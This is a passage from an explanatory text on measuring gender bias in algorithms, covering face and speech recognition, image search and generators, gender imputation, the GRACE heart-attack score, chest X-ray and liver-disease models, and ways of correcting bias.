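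Bad photographs are unlikely to explain this, because NIST uses good ones for this comparison. Photo quality matters much more for false non-matches, where a dark or badly angled picture can make a person unrecognisable. NIST's summary breaks down false non-matches by region of birth but not by sex, so it can't show whether these programs reject women more often.

#### From one comparison to a search

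Even a tiny false match rate can matter when a program compares one face with a whole database. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a program with a false match rate of one in a million. The program compares each visitor's face with all 500, so about 1 visitor in 2,000 will wrongly match someone on the list. If the casino has 10,000 visitors a day, about five of them will be wrongly matched each day.

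A higher false match rate for women therefore doesn't always mean that more women are wrongly matched. Suppose that the false match rate is 3 in a million for women and 1 in a million for men, and that a police database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men (the numbers are invented). If we ignore false matches between women and men, which are much rarer, a search for a woman has about a 6% chance of a false match and a search for a man about 8%. The program is three times as likely to confuse two women as two men, but the database contains four times as many men. If it held equal numbers of each, the women's risk would be about three times the men's.

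British police search a database of about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test by the National Physical Laboratory. When the right person was in the database, the face-recognition program found a match in more than 99% of searches at the setting the police used.

The test also measured how often the program returned someone when the right person was absent. At a lower threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The 5.5% figure averages these two rates, so a test that compared only races would not have shown the 25-fold difference between them.

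The Home Office answered that trained staff inspect every possible match and that no match counts as evidence on its own. Inspection reduces the harm if the staff can see that the faces differ. But the program selects faces that look alike, so its false matches are likely to include some that would fool a person too.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the police were also using old software, version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The manufacturer said that later versions were much less biased. The Home Office has since bought a different program. In tests, at some settings, it was highly accurate without significant differences between demographic groups. But the differences may return if a police force lowers the threshold to get more candidates.

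### Counting the words a recogniser gets wrong

The usual error measure for speech recognition is the *word error rate*. A person first writes down exactly what the speaker said. The tester then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this transcript into the program's version, and divides by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

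Suppose a woman says "she did not sign the form" and the program writes "she did sign the farm". It has deleted "not" and substituted "farm" for "form", so the word error rate is 2 in 6, or 33%. The measure gives both mistakes the same weight, although a reader would probably guess that "farm" should be "form" but could not tell that "not" was missing. A program that adds many words can have a rate above 100%.

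*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Rachael Tatman, 2017), an early test of speech recognition, found that captions were less accurate for women than for men. It checked the captions of videos by 80 speakers from five English-speaking regions, including Scotland and New Zealand. The speakers were reading the same list of words, so the women had not chosen harder ones. However, a list of separate words is not much like ordinary speech and gives a program no context to help it guess.

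Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, instead used recorded interviews to test programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Averaged across the five companies' programs, the word error rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. On average, the programs therefore made fewer errors for women than for men, and the difference was larger among Black speakers.

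Interviews are more realistic, but they make the cause of the gap harder to identify. If the men used more dialect or spoke less clearly into the microphone, the gap could come from how these particular men talked. The program's errors would still affect them in the same way.

The direction of the gap can also change with the language. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Giuseppe Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested openly available multilingual speech recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper. They found clear gaps between women and men across 19 languages, but which sex had the advantage depended on the language and the recogniser. A company that tests its recogniser in English therefore learns little about how well it works for women who speak another language.

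These results don't support the general claim that speech recognition works worse for women. They are a reason to test each product in each language, with enough speakers of both sexes. The number of speakers matters more than the number of words, because a thousand words from one woman mostly show how well the program recognizes her speech.

### Counting women in pictures of occupations

Researchers can compare the share of women in image search results for "doctor" with the actual share of doctors who are women, which governments publish in census and employment statistics. They can do this even though the search doesn't measure any particular doctor.

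*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, by Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson (2015), compared the proportions of women and men in Google's top image results for dozens of occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Women were 11% of the pictured chief executives but 27% of actual ones, and 25% of the pictured authors but 56% of actual ones. The results for some other occupations over-represented women, who were 64% of the pictured telemarketers but about half of actual ones. Overall, the pictures slightly under-represented women and somewhat exaggerated existing gender differences between occupations.

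Kay and colleagues also showed people search results with different proportions of women and then asked them to estimate the real proportions. The pictures shifted the estimates a little. The study measured beliefs only shortly after a search, so it doesn't show what years of seeing such pictures might do.

#### Image generators and language models

Researchers test an image generator in much the same way. They ask for "a photo of a doctor" many times, count how many of the pictures appear to show women, and compare the share with employment data. With a language model, they can ask for many short stories about a doctor and count the pronouns, or read the probabilities the model gives to "his" and "her" as the next word.

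An image generator cannot match the real statistics by always drawing the most likely person. If 27% of chief executives are women, guessing that any one of them is a man will be right 73% of the time. A generator that always drew the most likely chief executive would therefore never draw a woman, even though each picture would be reasonable on its own. To get the share right, the program has to vary its pictures in proportion to the real figures.

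When there are thousands of pictures, researchers often use another program to count the women, and that program's errors affect the result. Suppose an image generator produces pictures of 50 women and 50 men, all with darker skin, and the counting program makes mistakes at the rates Microsoft's did in 2017. The counting program will recognise about 40 of the women and wrongly count 3 of the men as women. The researchers will report that 43% of the pictures show women and may conclude that a balanced generator favours men.

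They can correct for this if they know the error rates. If q is the share that the program counts as women, and e<sub>w</sub> and e<sub>m</sub> are its error rates for women and men, the true share is

s = (q − e<sub>m</sub>) / (1 − e<sub>w</sub> − e<sub>m</sub>)

The corrected figure here is (0.426 − 0.060) / (1 − 0.208 − 0.060), or 50%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for generated faces as for the real faces on which they were measured. The safest way to check is to have people label a sample of the generated pictures.

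#### When the picture shows a particular person

Stereotypes about occupations can also cause a program to misdescribe a person in a photograph. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available models that take both pictures and text. In one test, the models received a photograph of a person at work and had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with either "his stethoscope" or "her stethoscope". Human labellers had already recorded whether each person looked like a woman or a man.

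Two of the six models had large gaps, in opposite directions. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 13 points higher for men. When a second person was in the photograph, these gaps grew to 45 and 36 points. The other four models had gaps of less than 5 points in the single-person test, which included only 69 women and 69 men. With so few people, a gap of 2.9 points amounts to two photographs and could easily be chance.

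When the same models wrote captions for photographs, the gaps between women and men were all below 2 points. This is partly because Xiang and colleagues counted a caption that says "a person" as correct, so a model could avoid errors by not mentioning gender. That may be a good way to write captions, but it means the two tests do not measure the same ability.

A few examples in the prompt could reverse a model's bias. Eight examples that showed only women moved MiniCPM's gap in the stethoscope test from 27.5 points against women to 27.2 points against men. Examples of one sex mostly increased the errors about the other. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in a product that adds its own examples.

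### Whether to compare with the present share or an equal one

Women made up 11% of Google's image results for chief executives, which was too low by any reasonable standard because it was well below both their actual 27% share of the job and an equal 50%. If a new search engine showed 40%, people would disagree about whether that was too many women, compared with the workforce, or too few, compared with an equal share.

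The argument for showing women at their present share of an occupation is that pictures give people information. Someone who wants to know what chief executives are like will get a false impression if half of those pictured are women, and may conclude that women are no longer underrepresented. The argument for showing equal numbers of women and men is that pictures also suggest who belongs in a job. Accurate pictures that show girls mostly men could help keep women's share where it is.

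Employment data can't settle the disagreement between these views, because both sides accept the same figure of 27%. Research can still narrow it. If an experiment showed that balanced pictures had no effect on girls' ambitions, the argument for an equal share would be much weaker. But if the pictures raised girls' ambitions and also misled people about the workforce, someone would have to decide which effect mattered more.

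Someone who wants the pictures to match the present share of women in an occupation still has to choose which country and year to use. A user in Iceland might expect Icelandic figures, and the American figures have changed since 2015. The choice also depends on what the pictures are for. A chart of the workforce should match the workforce, but a careers leaflet with four photographs might reasonably show two women and two men. As with Noble's search for "black girls", the dispute is about what the system should show.

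In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan studied 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Across 3,495 occupations and social roles, the women tended to look younger than the men. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Showing them at equal ages would therefore meet both standards, accuracy and equality, and the age gap in the images can't be defended as a faithful picture of working life.

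The distortion was largest for occupations with high status and pay. Guilbeault and colleagues also found it in the word associations of nine language models. When they had ChatGPT write CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and when it rated CVs, it rated older men highest. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened participants' age-related beliefs about women and men and affected whom they would prefer to hire.

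A test that only counted women would have missed all this, because a search engine could show the right share of women managers and still pick pictures in which they look ten years younger than the men.

### When a face or a name stands in for gender

Every comparison between women and men requires someone to decide who belongs in which group. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the parliamentarians using their names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. The companies had not explained whether their programs were meant to detect sex or gender identity. An "error" in *Gender Shades* is therefore a mismatch between a program's output and the researchers' label.

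For most parliamentarians, the label presumably matched how they would have described themselves. But if the labellers took a transgender woman for a man, a program that called her "male" would count as correct. Neither of the two labels would be right for a non-binary person. More photographs or a better program can't fix this, because a face or a name doesn't show how someone identifies, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

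Many researchers conclude that programs should not guess gender at all. Others rely on such guesses to find discrimination, as Coots and colleagues did when they inferred gender from first names in their lending audit. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that both groups have a point because they are answering different questions.

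Dong and Wang distinguish whether guessing someone's gender is *legitimate* from whether the result is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They call a guess illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By this standard, they consider every guess illegitimate to some degree, even a correct one, because it assumes that an outsider can read gender from a face or name. They illustrate the distinction with an oppressive state that has no right to use an algorithm to pick out people it wants to mistreat, even if the algorithm classifies people accurately.

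A distinction from the writer Julia Serano helps show how an illegitimate guess about someone's gender can produce a valid result. *Traditional sexism* targets women and femininity, while *oppositional sexism* targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and non-binary people. Traditional sexism often depends on how someone is perceived. A man who shouts at women in the street may treat a non-binary person the same way if he takes them for a woman. Similarly, when a recruiter has only a CV, the gender suggested by the name could influence the decision, whether or not the applicant identifies that way. Guesses about perceived gender can therefore measure this kind of discrimination well, although they may be wrong about how particular people identify.

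This argument is strongest when the person or program making the decision has the same clue as the researcher, as a recruiter who reads names does. This is less clearly true of the lending audit, where the concern was that a model without sex as an input overestimated women's risk. The audit used names as a proxy for borrowers' sex, so its result depends on how well names indicate sex, which can be checked on people whose sex is known. The argument also works for generated pictures, because the people in them don't exist and have no identity beyond how they look.

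Dong and Wang still consider counting the women in generated images somewhat illegitimate, because it reinforces the idea that women look a certain way. One can doubt whether counting generated faces restricts anyone's freedom, but this matters little because Dong and Wang allow such counts when the benefit is large enough and there is no reasonable alternative.

They set conditions that would rule out much current practice. Researchers should define narrowly what they are guessing, such as "perceived gender based on a name", report results only for groups, and use self-reported gender where they can get it. Dong and Wang suggest, for example, that studies of screen time in films would probably get better results by identifying the actors and looking up their biographies than by guessing gender from each frame.

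They also recommend using probabilities instead of assigning each person to one category. Suppose 60% of people called Alex are women, and a lender has 100 borrowers with that name. A program that gives each person the more likely label will count 100 women. Adding up the probabilities gives 60, which is the right total for the group, although it doesn't show which borrowers are women.

If all such estimates were rejected, no one could show that a lender forbidden to record sex was overcharging women. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car lending, and opponents of its regulation attacked the estimates as statistically invalid.

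None of this helps to detect discrimination against transgender and non-binary people as such. To find out whether a speech recogniser makes errors more often with non-binary speakers, a tester has to ask speakers their gender and record enough who say they are non-binary.

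## Finding the cause of the error: medical risk scores and diagnosis

If a hospital's model misses more ill women than ill men, the hospital could train it on more women, change how it uses a blood test, or correct the diagnoses in the hospital's records. Each fix addresses a different cause and may not affect the others. Medicine is a good field for learning to distinguish these causes because researchers often have the inputs, predictions and outcomes for the same patients.

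### Five causes and their tests

An investigator should first find out whether the model ranks women inaccurately or gives women as a group scores that are too low or too high. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that if a model ranks women as accurately as it ranks men, the hospital can change unequal error rates by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. If it ranks women less accurately, moving the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms, and the hospital needs a better model.

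Five common causes can produce one or both of these faults:

| Cause | Pattern in the errors | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few women in the data | The model ranks women worse than men, with mistakes in both directions | Train it on different shares of women, with the total number of patients and of ill patients fixed |
| An input means something different in women | At a given value of the input, the predicted risk is wrong for women in one direction | Compare predicted and actual rates by sex at each value, then give the input its own weight for women |
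| The disease presents differently in women | The model misses mainly women with certain symptoms | Compare women and men who have the same symptoms, which should close the gap |
| A missing input | Women's ranking stays poor even in a model trained on many women | Measure the new input and add it |
| Worse labels for women | The gap depends on whose records the model is tested on | Have experts relabel a sample without seeing the model's answers |

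The patterns overlap. If women with a disease often have unusual symptoms, a model trained on few women will miss these cases, and adding more women to the training data will help even though the symptoms are the underlying difficulty. The tests are better evidence than the patterns because each test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

### How the GRACE score underestimated women's risk

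Doctors use the GRACE score (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) to estimate the risk of death after a heart attack. Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*, tested version 2.0 on 420,781 patients in the UK and Switzerland. All had non-ST-elevation heart attacks, a common type that lacks a particular sign on the heart trace.

The score uses eight facts recorded on arrival: age, heart rate, blood pressure, the severity of any heart failure, whether the heart had stopped, changes on the heart trace, and the blood levels of troponin, which damaged heart muscle releases, and creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys work badly. It doesn't use the patient's sex. If the predicted risk of dying in hospital is above 3%, guidelines recommend early invasive treatment, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries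 within about a day and open any blockage they find.

GRACE 2.0 had an AUC of 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. With so many patients, chance can't explain the difference. In the UK, 5.8% of the women and 3.9% of the men died in hospital. The score underestimated the risk of death for both sexes, but more so for women. As a result, it put some women whose real risk was above 3% in the low-to-intermediate group, for which it does not indicate early invasive treatment.

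It is less clear how many women lost treatment because of this. Among Swiss patients with a recorded treatment time, 81% of women in the low-to-intermediate-risk group had early invasive treatment, compared with 75% of women in the high-risk group. For men, the figures were 85% and 78%. Doctors were evidently not following the score closely, since they treated high-risk patients early less often. The score also can't explain why women got less early treatment than men in the same risk group.

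#### Suspects among the inputs

Creatinine seems the most likely cause of the error. The women in the UK data had a lower median level than the men, 0.9 against 1.1 milligrams per decilitre, which lowered their scores. But their kidneys were working less well, with an estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function that takes sex into account, of 62, compared with 73 for the men. The women were also about seven years older, which explains some of that difference. Women tend to have less muscle, the source of creatinine, so the same level indicates worse kidney function in a woman than in a man.

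The grade of heart failure may mislead in the opposite direction. More women than men arrived with fluid in their lungs, but they were no more likely to be in shock. Wenzl and colleagues suggest that some of the women's worse grades had causes other than the heart attack. One input may therefore understate women's risk while another overstates it, so the combined effect has to be measured.

The disease itself also differs by sex. Arterial plaque has more often worn away at its surface in women than in men, and no input records this.

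Once Wenzl and colleagues adjusted for patients' characteristics on arrival, women were no more likely than men to die. The error therefore probably comes from how the score weighs those characteristics, or from leaving some of them out. Adding a fixed amount to every woman's score would correct it only crudely.

Some of the deaths that the score failed to predict could also have occurred because women received less treatment. In the UK, 48% of the women had an angiogram, the X-ray of the heart's arteries that precedes invasive treatment, compared with 62% of the men. But the score also performed worse for women in well-equipped university hospitals and among patients whose arteries doctors had opened, so unequal treatment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

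To find how much of the underestimate came from creatinine, a researcher could rerun the old score with the filtration rate in its place. Wenzl and colleagues instead rebuilt the whole score.

#### GRACE 3.0

The new score consists of two models, one trained only on women and the other only on men. Both use the original eight inputs and the old score's estimate. Each model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. As a result, a rise in heart rate, for example, can change the prediction a lot at some levels and hardly at all at others. In the fitted models, heart rate influenced predictions more for men than for women.

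Wenzl and colleagues trained the models on 309,083 patients from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They tested them on another 77,508 from the same countries and then on 20,727 Swiss patients:

| AUC for death in hospital | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE 2.0, UK and Swiss patients | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GRACE 3.0, UK patients held back from training | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GRACE 3.0, Swiss patients | 0.91 | 0.87 |

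The rise from 0.82 to 0.87 for women overstates the improvement, because the second figure comes only from Swiss patients, whose deaths may be easier to predict. The UK patients, who made up most of the group behind the first figure, are a fairer comparison. Among them, the gain was about 0.02 for each sex.

The predictions were also well calibrated. In the UK test data, the new score moved 7.9% of the women up into the high-risk group and 2.7% down, compared with 3.6% of the men up and 5.8% down. The death rate in the lower-risk group did not rise for either sex, so these shifts did not come from putting men in the wrong group. In Switzerland, nearly as many women moved down (4.8%) as up (5.6%).

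The new score also used more recent patients and a more flexible method, so these results don't show that separating the sexes caused the improvement. Predictions improved as much for men as for women. Comparing the new score with a single model, trained by the same method on everyone and given sex as an input, would show how much the separation added.

In *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* (2025), Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues then used data on 609,063 patients from ten countries. They tested GRACE 3.0 in the seven countries that had not supplied its training data, including Sweden, Spain and Czechia. The pooled AUC was 0.90, and the gain over GRACE 2.0 was again 0.02. The main article reports these figures for women and men together and leaves the results by sex to an appendix, although differences between the sexes were the reason for building the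 new score. On average, the predictions were close to the actual death rate across the seven countries, but the margin of error was wide enough that a hospital in a new country should check them against its own deaths.

#### What the remaining gap means

GRACE 3.0 still ranks women's risk less accurately than men's, with the same gap of 0.04 as before. Most of the five causes explain this gap poorly. About 6,500 of the women in the training data died in hospital, which is plenty to learn from. A model fitted only to women can give creatinine whatever weight suits women. Hospitals also rarely make mistakes about whether a patient has died.

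The error could still come from a missing input. For example, a history of depression was twice as common among the Swiss women as among the men, and earlier research had found that its link to death after a heart attack differed by sex. Researchers could test this by adding such inputs and checking whether the AUC rises more for women than for men.

The gap may also not be a fault in the model, because AUC depends on how much patients' risks differ as well as on how good the model is. Suppose a model predicts everyone's risk exactly. Half the men have a 1% risk of death and half have 9%, while half the women have 4% and half have 6%. Both sexes have an average risk of 5%, but the AUC is 0.71 for men and only 0.55 for women, because the women's risks differ less.

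The heart patients show some sign of this. The middle half of the UK women were aged 66 to 84, a range of 18 years, while the middle half of the men were aged 58 to 79, a range of 21 years. Researchers could select a group of men whose ages and conditions are spread like the women's and recalculate the men's AUC. If it fell to the women's level, the difference in spread would be enough to explain the gap, without any fault in the model.

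A more serious doubt about the 3% threshold is that, when researchers combined data from several trials, patients above it did not benefit more from early treatment than patients below it. Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues therefore built another model to predict the benefit itself, using a Danish trial that randomly assigned patients to early or later treatment. Among the patients for whom the model predicted a large benefit, early treatment reduced the share who died or had further serious heart trouble by 14 percentage points. Among the others, it made no clear difference. The first group was younger than the second and included more women.

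This analysis reused data from an old trial and tested the model on only 1,036 patients, and the model's developers say it needs further trials before doctors use it. But the result weakens the assumption that raising women's predicted risk above 3% gets treatment to those who need it. As with the Austrian jobseekers, a person's risk is a poor guide to how far help would reduce that risk.

### Changing the share of women in chest X-ray data

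Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, directly tested whether having too few women in the data causes errors. They trained neural networks to find 14 diseases in chest X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health collection, varying the share of training images that came from women between 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

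Larrazabal and colleagues kept the total number of images the same and gave the women's and men's sets equal numbers of cases of each disease. Otherwise, a model trained on fewer women might also have been trained on fewer images or fewer ill people, and they could not have told which difference affected the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections of patients.

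Models trained on only one gender did worse on the other. Even when women made up 25% of the training data, the average AUC for women was significantly lower than when they made up 50%. The results held for two other types of network and for CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford.

Larrazabal and colleagues showed that a shortage of women in the training images can cause errors, but the real collections are not very unbalanced. Women supplied 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of those in CheXpert. In the experiment, models whose training images were half women did about as well on women as models trained on women alone, so a gap in a model trained on 43.5% women may well have another cause.

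#### Anatomy or records

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) looked for that other cause in the same two collections by ruling out possible explanations one at a time.

They first varied the share of women again, using one image per patient. On the NIH images, models detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, better in men even when every training image came from a woman. On the CheXpert images, the gap was reversed. A shortage of women can't explain either result, and a fixed biological difference should not change direction between two American hospitals.

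Weng and colleagues next tested whether breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs on an X-ray, explained the gap. They cropped out the lower two fifths of every image and retrained the models. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained.

Finally, they tested each model on the collection it had not been trained on. A large gap between women and men appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever collection the model had learned from. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from the test data and not from what the models learned.

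Bad labels are one possible cause. Software extracted the diagnoses from doctors' reports, and it could record "no change from previous" as a healthy result even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Weng and colleagues found signs of many such errors, especially in the NIH collection, but did not show that they were worse for women. The collections could also differ in image quality or mix of patients, and the researchers concluded that the cause is still unknown. Radiologists could test the labels directly by relabeling a few hundred of the NIH images, half of them of women.

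Even a large difference in labels is hard to interpret. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, signs of COPD, a chronic lung disease, are labelled more than three times as often for men as for women. Women are labelled "normal" 15 to 20 percentage points more often. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict COPD more often in men and miss it in women. The labels might still be correct if the men had smoked more, but doctors may instead have been quicker to recognise the disease in men.

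### Missed findings and the shared threshold

Recent studies disagree about whether X-ray models work worse for women. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men in all three collections it examined and links this to the make-up of the training data. That explanation fits PadChest poorly, because it has almost as many images of women as of men.

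*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with doctors' reports rather than on a list of diagnoses. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists also read, the model was about as accurate as they were, but its false negative rates differed more between women and men than theirs did. Because the radiologists read the same images, this is evidence that the model's larger gap is not simply due to women's X-rays being harder to read.

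Yang and colleagues then tested CheXzero on 39,053 PadChest images that radiologists had labelled. For 31 of 48 findings, the false negative rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. The published margin of error of about 2 points is far too small for so few images. If about half of them showed women, chance alone could move the gap by 15 points or more.

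In MIMIC, a larger collection from Boston, CheXzero wrongly labelled women as healthy more often than it did men. In general, the groups it wrongly labelled as healthy more often were those it wrongly labelled as ill less often. This happens when a group's scores are too low for the threshold, even if the model ranks patients within that group well.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested this distinction on a much larger scale, with 117 chest X-ray models built from nine publicly available image-processing networks. In four of the five collections with data on sex, no model ranked women and men significantly differently. But when both sexes shared the same threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 93 of the 117 models on the MIMIC images, 55 on the CheXpert images and none on the NIH images.

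The tests could have missed AUC gaps smaller than about 0.035, so they don't prove that the models rank women and men equally well. But the results make a shared threshold a more likely explanation for the unequal error rates than a general inability to read women's X-rays. Before setting separate thresholds, a hospital should check whether the scores are calibrated for each sex, because calibrated scores can also produce unequal error rates, as they can when predicting reoffending.

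The exception was PadChest, where 8 of 54 models performed significantly differently in women and men. Seven of the eight detected an enlarged heart, and all seven performed better in women, by 0.023 to 0.036 in AUC. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that models also recognise Alzheimer's in brain scans more reliably in women. The five causes apply equally well to errors that disadvantage men.

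#### General-purpose models

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial models that people also use for writing and conversation. They asked the models whether chest X-rays showed an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or fluid around the lungs. For each finding, they used 1,500 images, with equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers with and without the finding. They matched the sexes roughly by age and did not tell the models anyone's sex. With this design, differences in base rates cannot explain any gap between women and men.

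All three models had a slightly higher AUC for men on the first two findings, by 0.007 to 0.045, with no consistent difference on the third. Most of these gaps could be due to chance. The clearest differences were in false alarms. Among patients without an enlarged heart, Gemini wrongly reported one in 60% of women and 51% of men. Among patients without fluid in the lungs, Claude wrongly reported it in 58% of women and 50% of men. These errors were in the opposite direction from CheXzero's, because healthy women had more false alarms than healthy men.

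The gaps between women and men were small compared with the models' other faults. GPT-5.4 ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.84 for fluid in the lungs, but when it had to answer yes or no, it found only 4% of the cases, missing nearly all of them in both women and men.

### Liver disease and a misleading balance

Many researchers have used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which contains the blood test results of 583 people, to build models that detect liver disease. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four types of these models and calculated their error rates by sex. The data include only 142 women. Straw and Wu trained and tested each type 100 times, with these average results:

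| Model | Accuracy | How much higher women's false negative rate was | How much higher men's false positive rate was | Women's extra false negative rate after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.2% | 21.0 points | 7.4 points | 12.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 71.3% | 24.1 points | 18.2 points | 29.2 points |
| Support vector machine | 79.4% | 2.6 points | 7.4 points | −4.6 points |
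| Naïve Bayes | 71.5% | 19.3 points | 8.2 points | 19.8 points |

Earlier papers had recommended random forests and logistic regression as the best models for these data, but those two had the widest gaps between women and men in missed disease. A researcher who chose a model by its published accuracy would have picked one that missed many more ill women than ill men. In Straw and Wu's own tests, however, the support vector machine was the most accurate model and had the smallest gap, so accuracy and equality did not conflict.

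Every model missed disease more often in women and gave more false alarms in men. This again suggests that women's scores were too low for a shared threshold. Poor ranking may also have contributed, but the paper's AUC figures can't show whether it did. They were calculated from the final yes-or-no answers, which contain no information about how the model ranked people who got the same answer. As a result, the AUC gap for each model is exactly half the difference between the two error gaps.

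Straw and Wu tried to close the gap by balancing the data. They created artificial patients by blending the records of real ones until the data included 595 women and 595 men. The gap narrowed for the random forest but widened by 5 points for logistic regression. They conclude that the right remedy depends on the type of model.

Their table of patient numbers suggests another explanation. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced data, the shares were 31% and 54%, because most of the artificial women were healthy. The models were therefore trained on more women, but those women were much less likely to be ill, which could easily lead a model to miss more ill women. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of ill patients of each sex fixed.

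Artificial patients also add no new information about women, so if the problem is that 142 women are too few, only data from more real women will help. Straw and Wu suspect that the blood tests are part of the problem. Albumin, a protein made by the liver, was more closely related to disease in the men than in the women, and two liver enzymes were relatively more informative for the women. With so few women, some of these differences could be due to chance. Doctors may also have missed liver disease in some of the women recorded as healthy.

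#### Training on one sex and testing on the other

Another way to check whether the inputs mean the same thing in women and men is to train a model on one sex and test it on the other. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* did this for liver cancer, using the health records of people with fatty liver disease. A model trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women, which had to predict the cancer further in advance, had an AUC of 0.838 for women and 0.773 for men.

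Each model did worse on the sex it wasn't trained on, which suggests that some of the warning signs differ between men and women. If women's cancers were merely harder to predict, the model trained on women should not have done worse on men. But a model trained on everyone did better than either, so many of the signs must be shared. Separate models, as with GRACE 3.0, can each learn their own weights, but each has fewer examples to learn from. Whether to build them therefore depends partly on how many patients there are.

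#### When a separate model does not help

*Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* used models to predict who had fatty liver disease and how severe it was. Training the models separately by sex improved the predictions for men, but those for women remained poor, as would be expected if the models lacked information relevant to women's risk. The paper attributes this to data sets traditionally leaving out hormonal and reproductive factors that affect women's risk.

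This is plausible, but a separate model could also perform poorly because there were too few women or because the women were more alike. To test the explanation, researchers would have to record a factor such as age at menopause for the same women, add it to the model and see whether the model ranked new patients better.

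## Correcting the error and checking the correction

Knowing the cause of an error narrows the possible corrections but usually leaves more than one. If a hospital's risk score is too low for women because of one blood test, the hospital can replace the test, give the model each patient's sex, build a separate model for women, or adjust the existing model's scores. These options need different amounts of data, and most require knowing a person's sex when the decision is made, which the law sometimes forbids.

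### The possible corrections

| Correction | What it can fix | Needs the person's sex at the decision? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better inputs | Poor ranking of women, or an input that means something different in women | Only if someone calculates the new input from sex | Someone has to collect them |
| Sex as an input | Scores that are too high or too low for women on average | Yes | Often moves every woman's score by the same amount |
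| Separate models | Inputs that need different weights for women and men | Yes | Each model has fewer people to learn from |
| Recalibration by group | Scores that are wrong for women at particular levels | Yes | Doesn't improve the ranking among women |
| Separate thresholds | Unequal decisions or error rates | Yes | Can treat equal risks unequally |
| Reweighted training data | Patterns learned from prejudiced or unbalanced records | No, only in training | Can distort the predicted risks |
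| Not using the system | Harm from the system itself | No | Whatever replaces it may be worse |

Better inputs, when they exist, are usually the best correction because they distinguish one woman from another. A lender that learns an applicant has paid her rent on time for years can adjust her estimated risk individually, whereas learning that she is a woman lets it adjust the estimate only by the average difference between women and men. Separate models for women and men can also improve the ranking if there are enough women to train one, as there were for GRACE 3.0.

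Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing the model itself. Using people who were not in the training data, the developers compare predicted with actual rates for women and men separately, then replace each score with the actual rate for people of that sex who received it. The sex-blind lender that predicted 14% for everyone would now predict 10% for women and 15% for men. As long as higher scores stay higher after the change, the ranking among women stays the same, and so does their AUC.

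Separate thresholds for women and men can also correct the error. If every woman's score is 4 points too high, raising the women's threshold by 4 points leads to the same decisions as subtracting 4 from their scores. But people also use separate thresholds to equalise precision or error rates, and then the thresholds may override correct scores, as they would have with COMPAS.

### Recalibration compared with equal error rates

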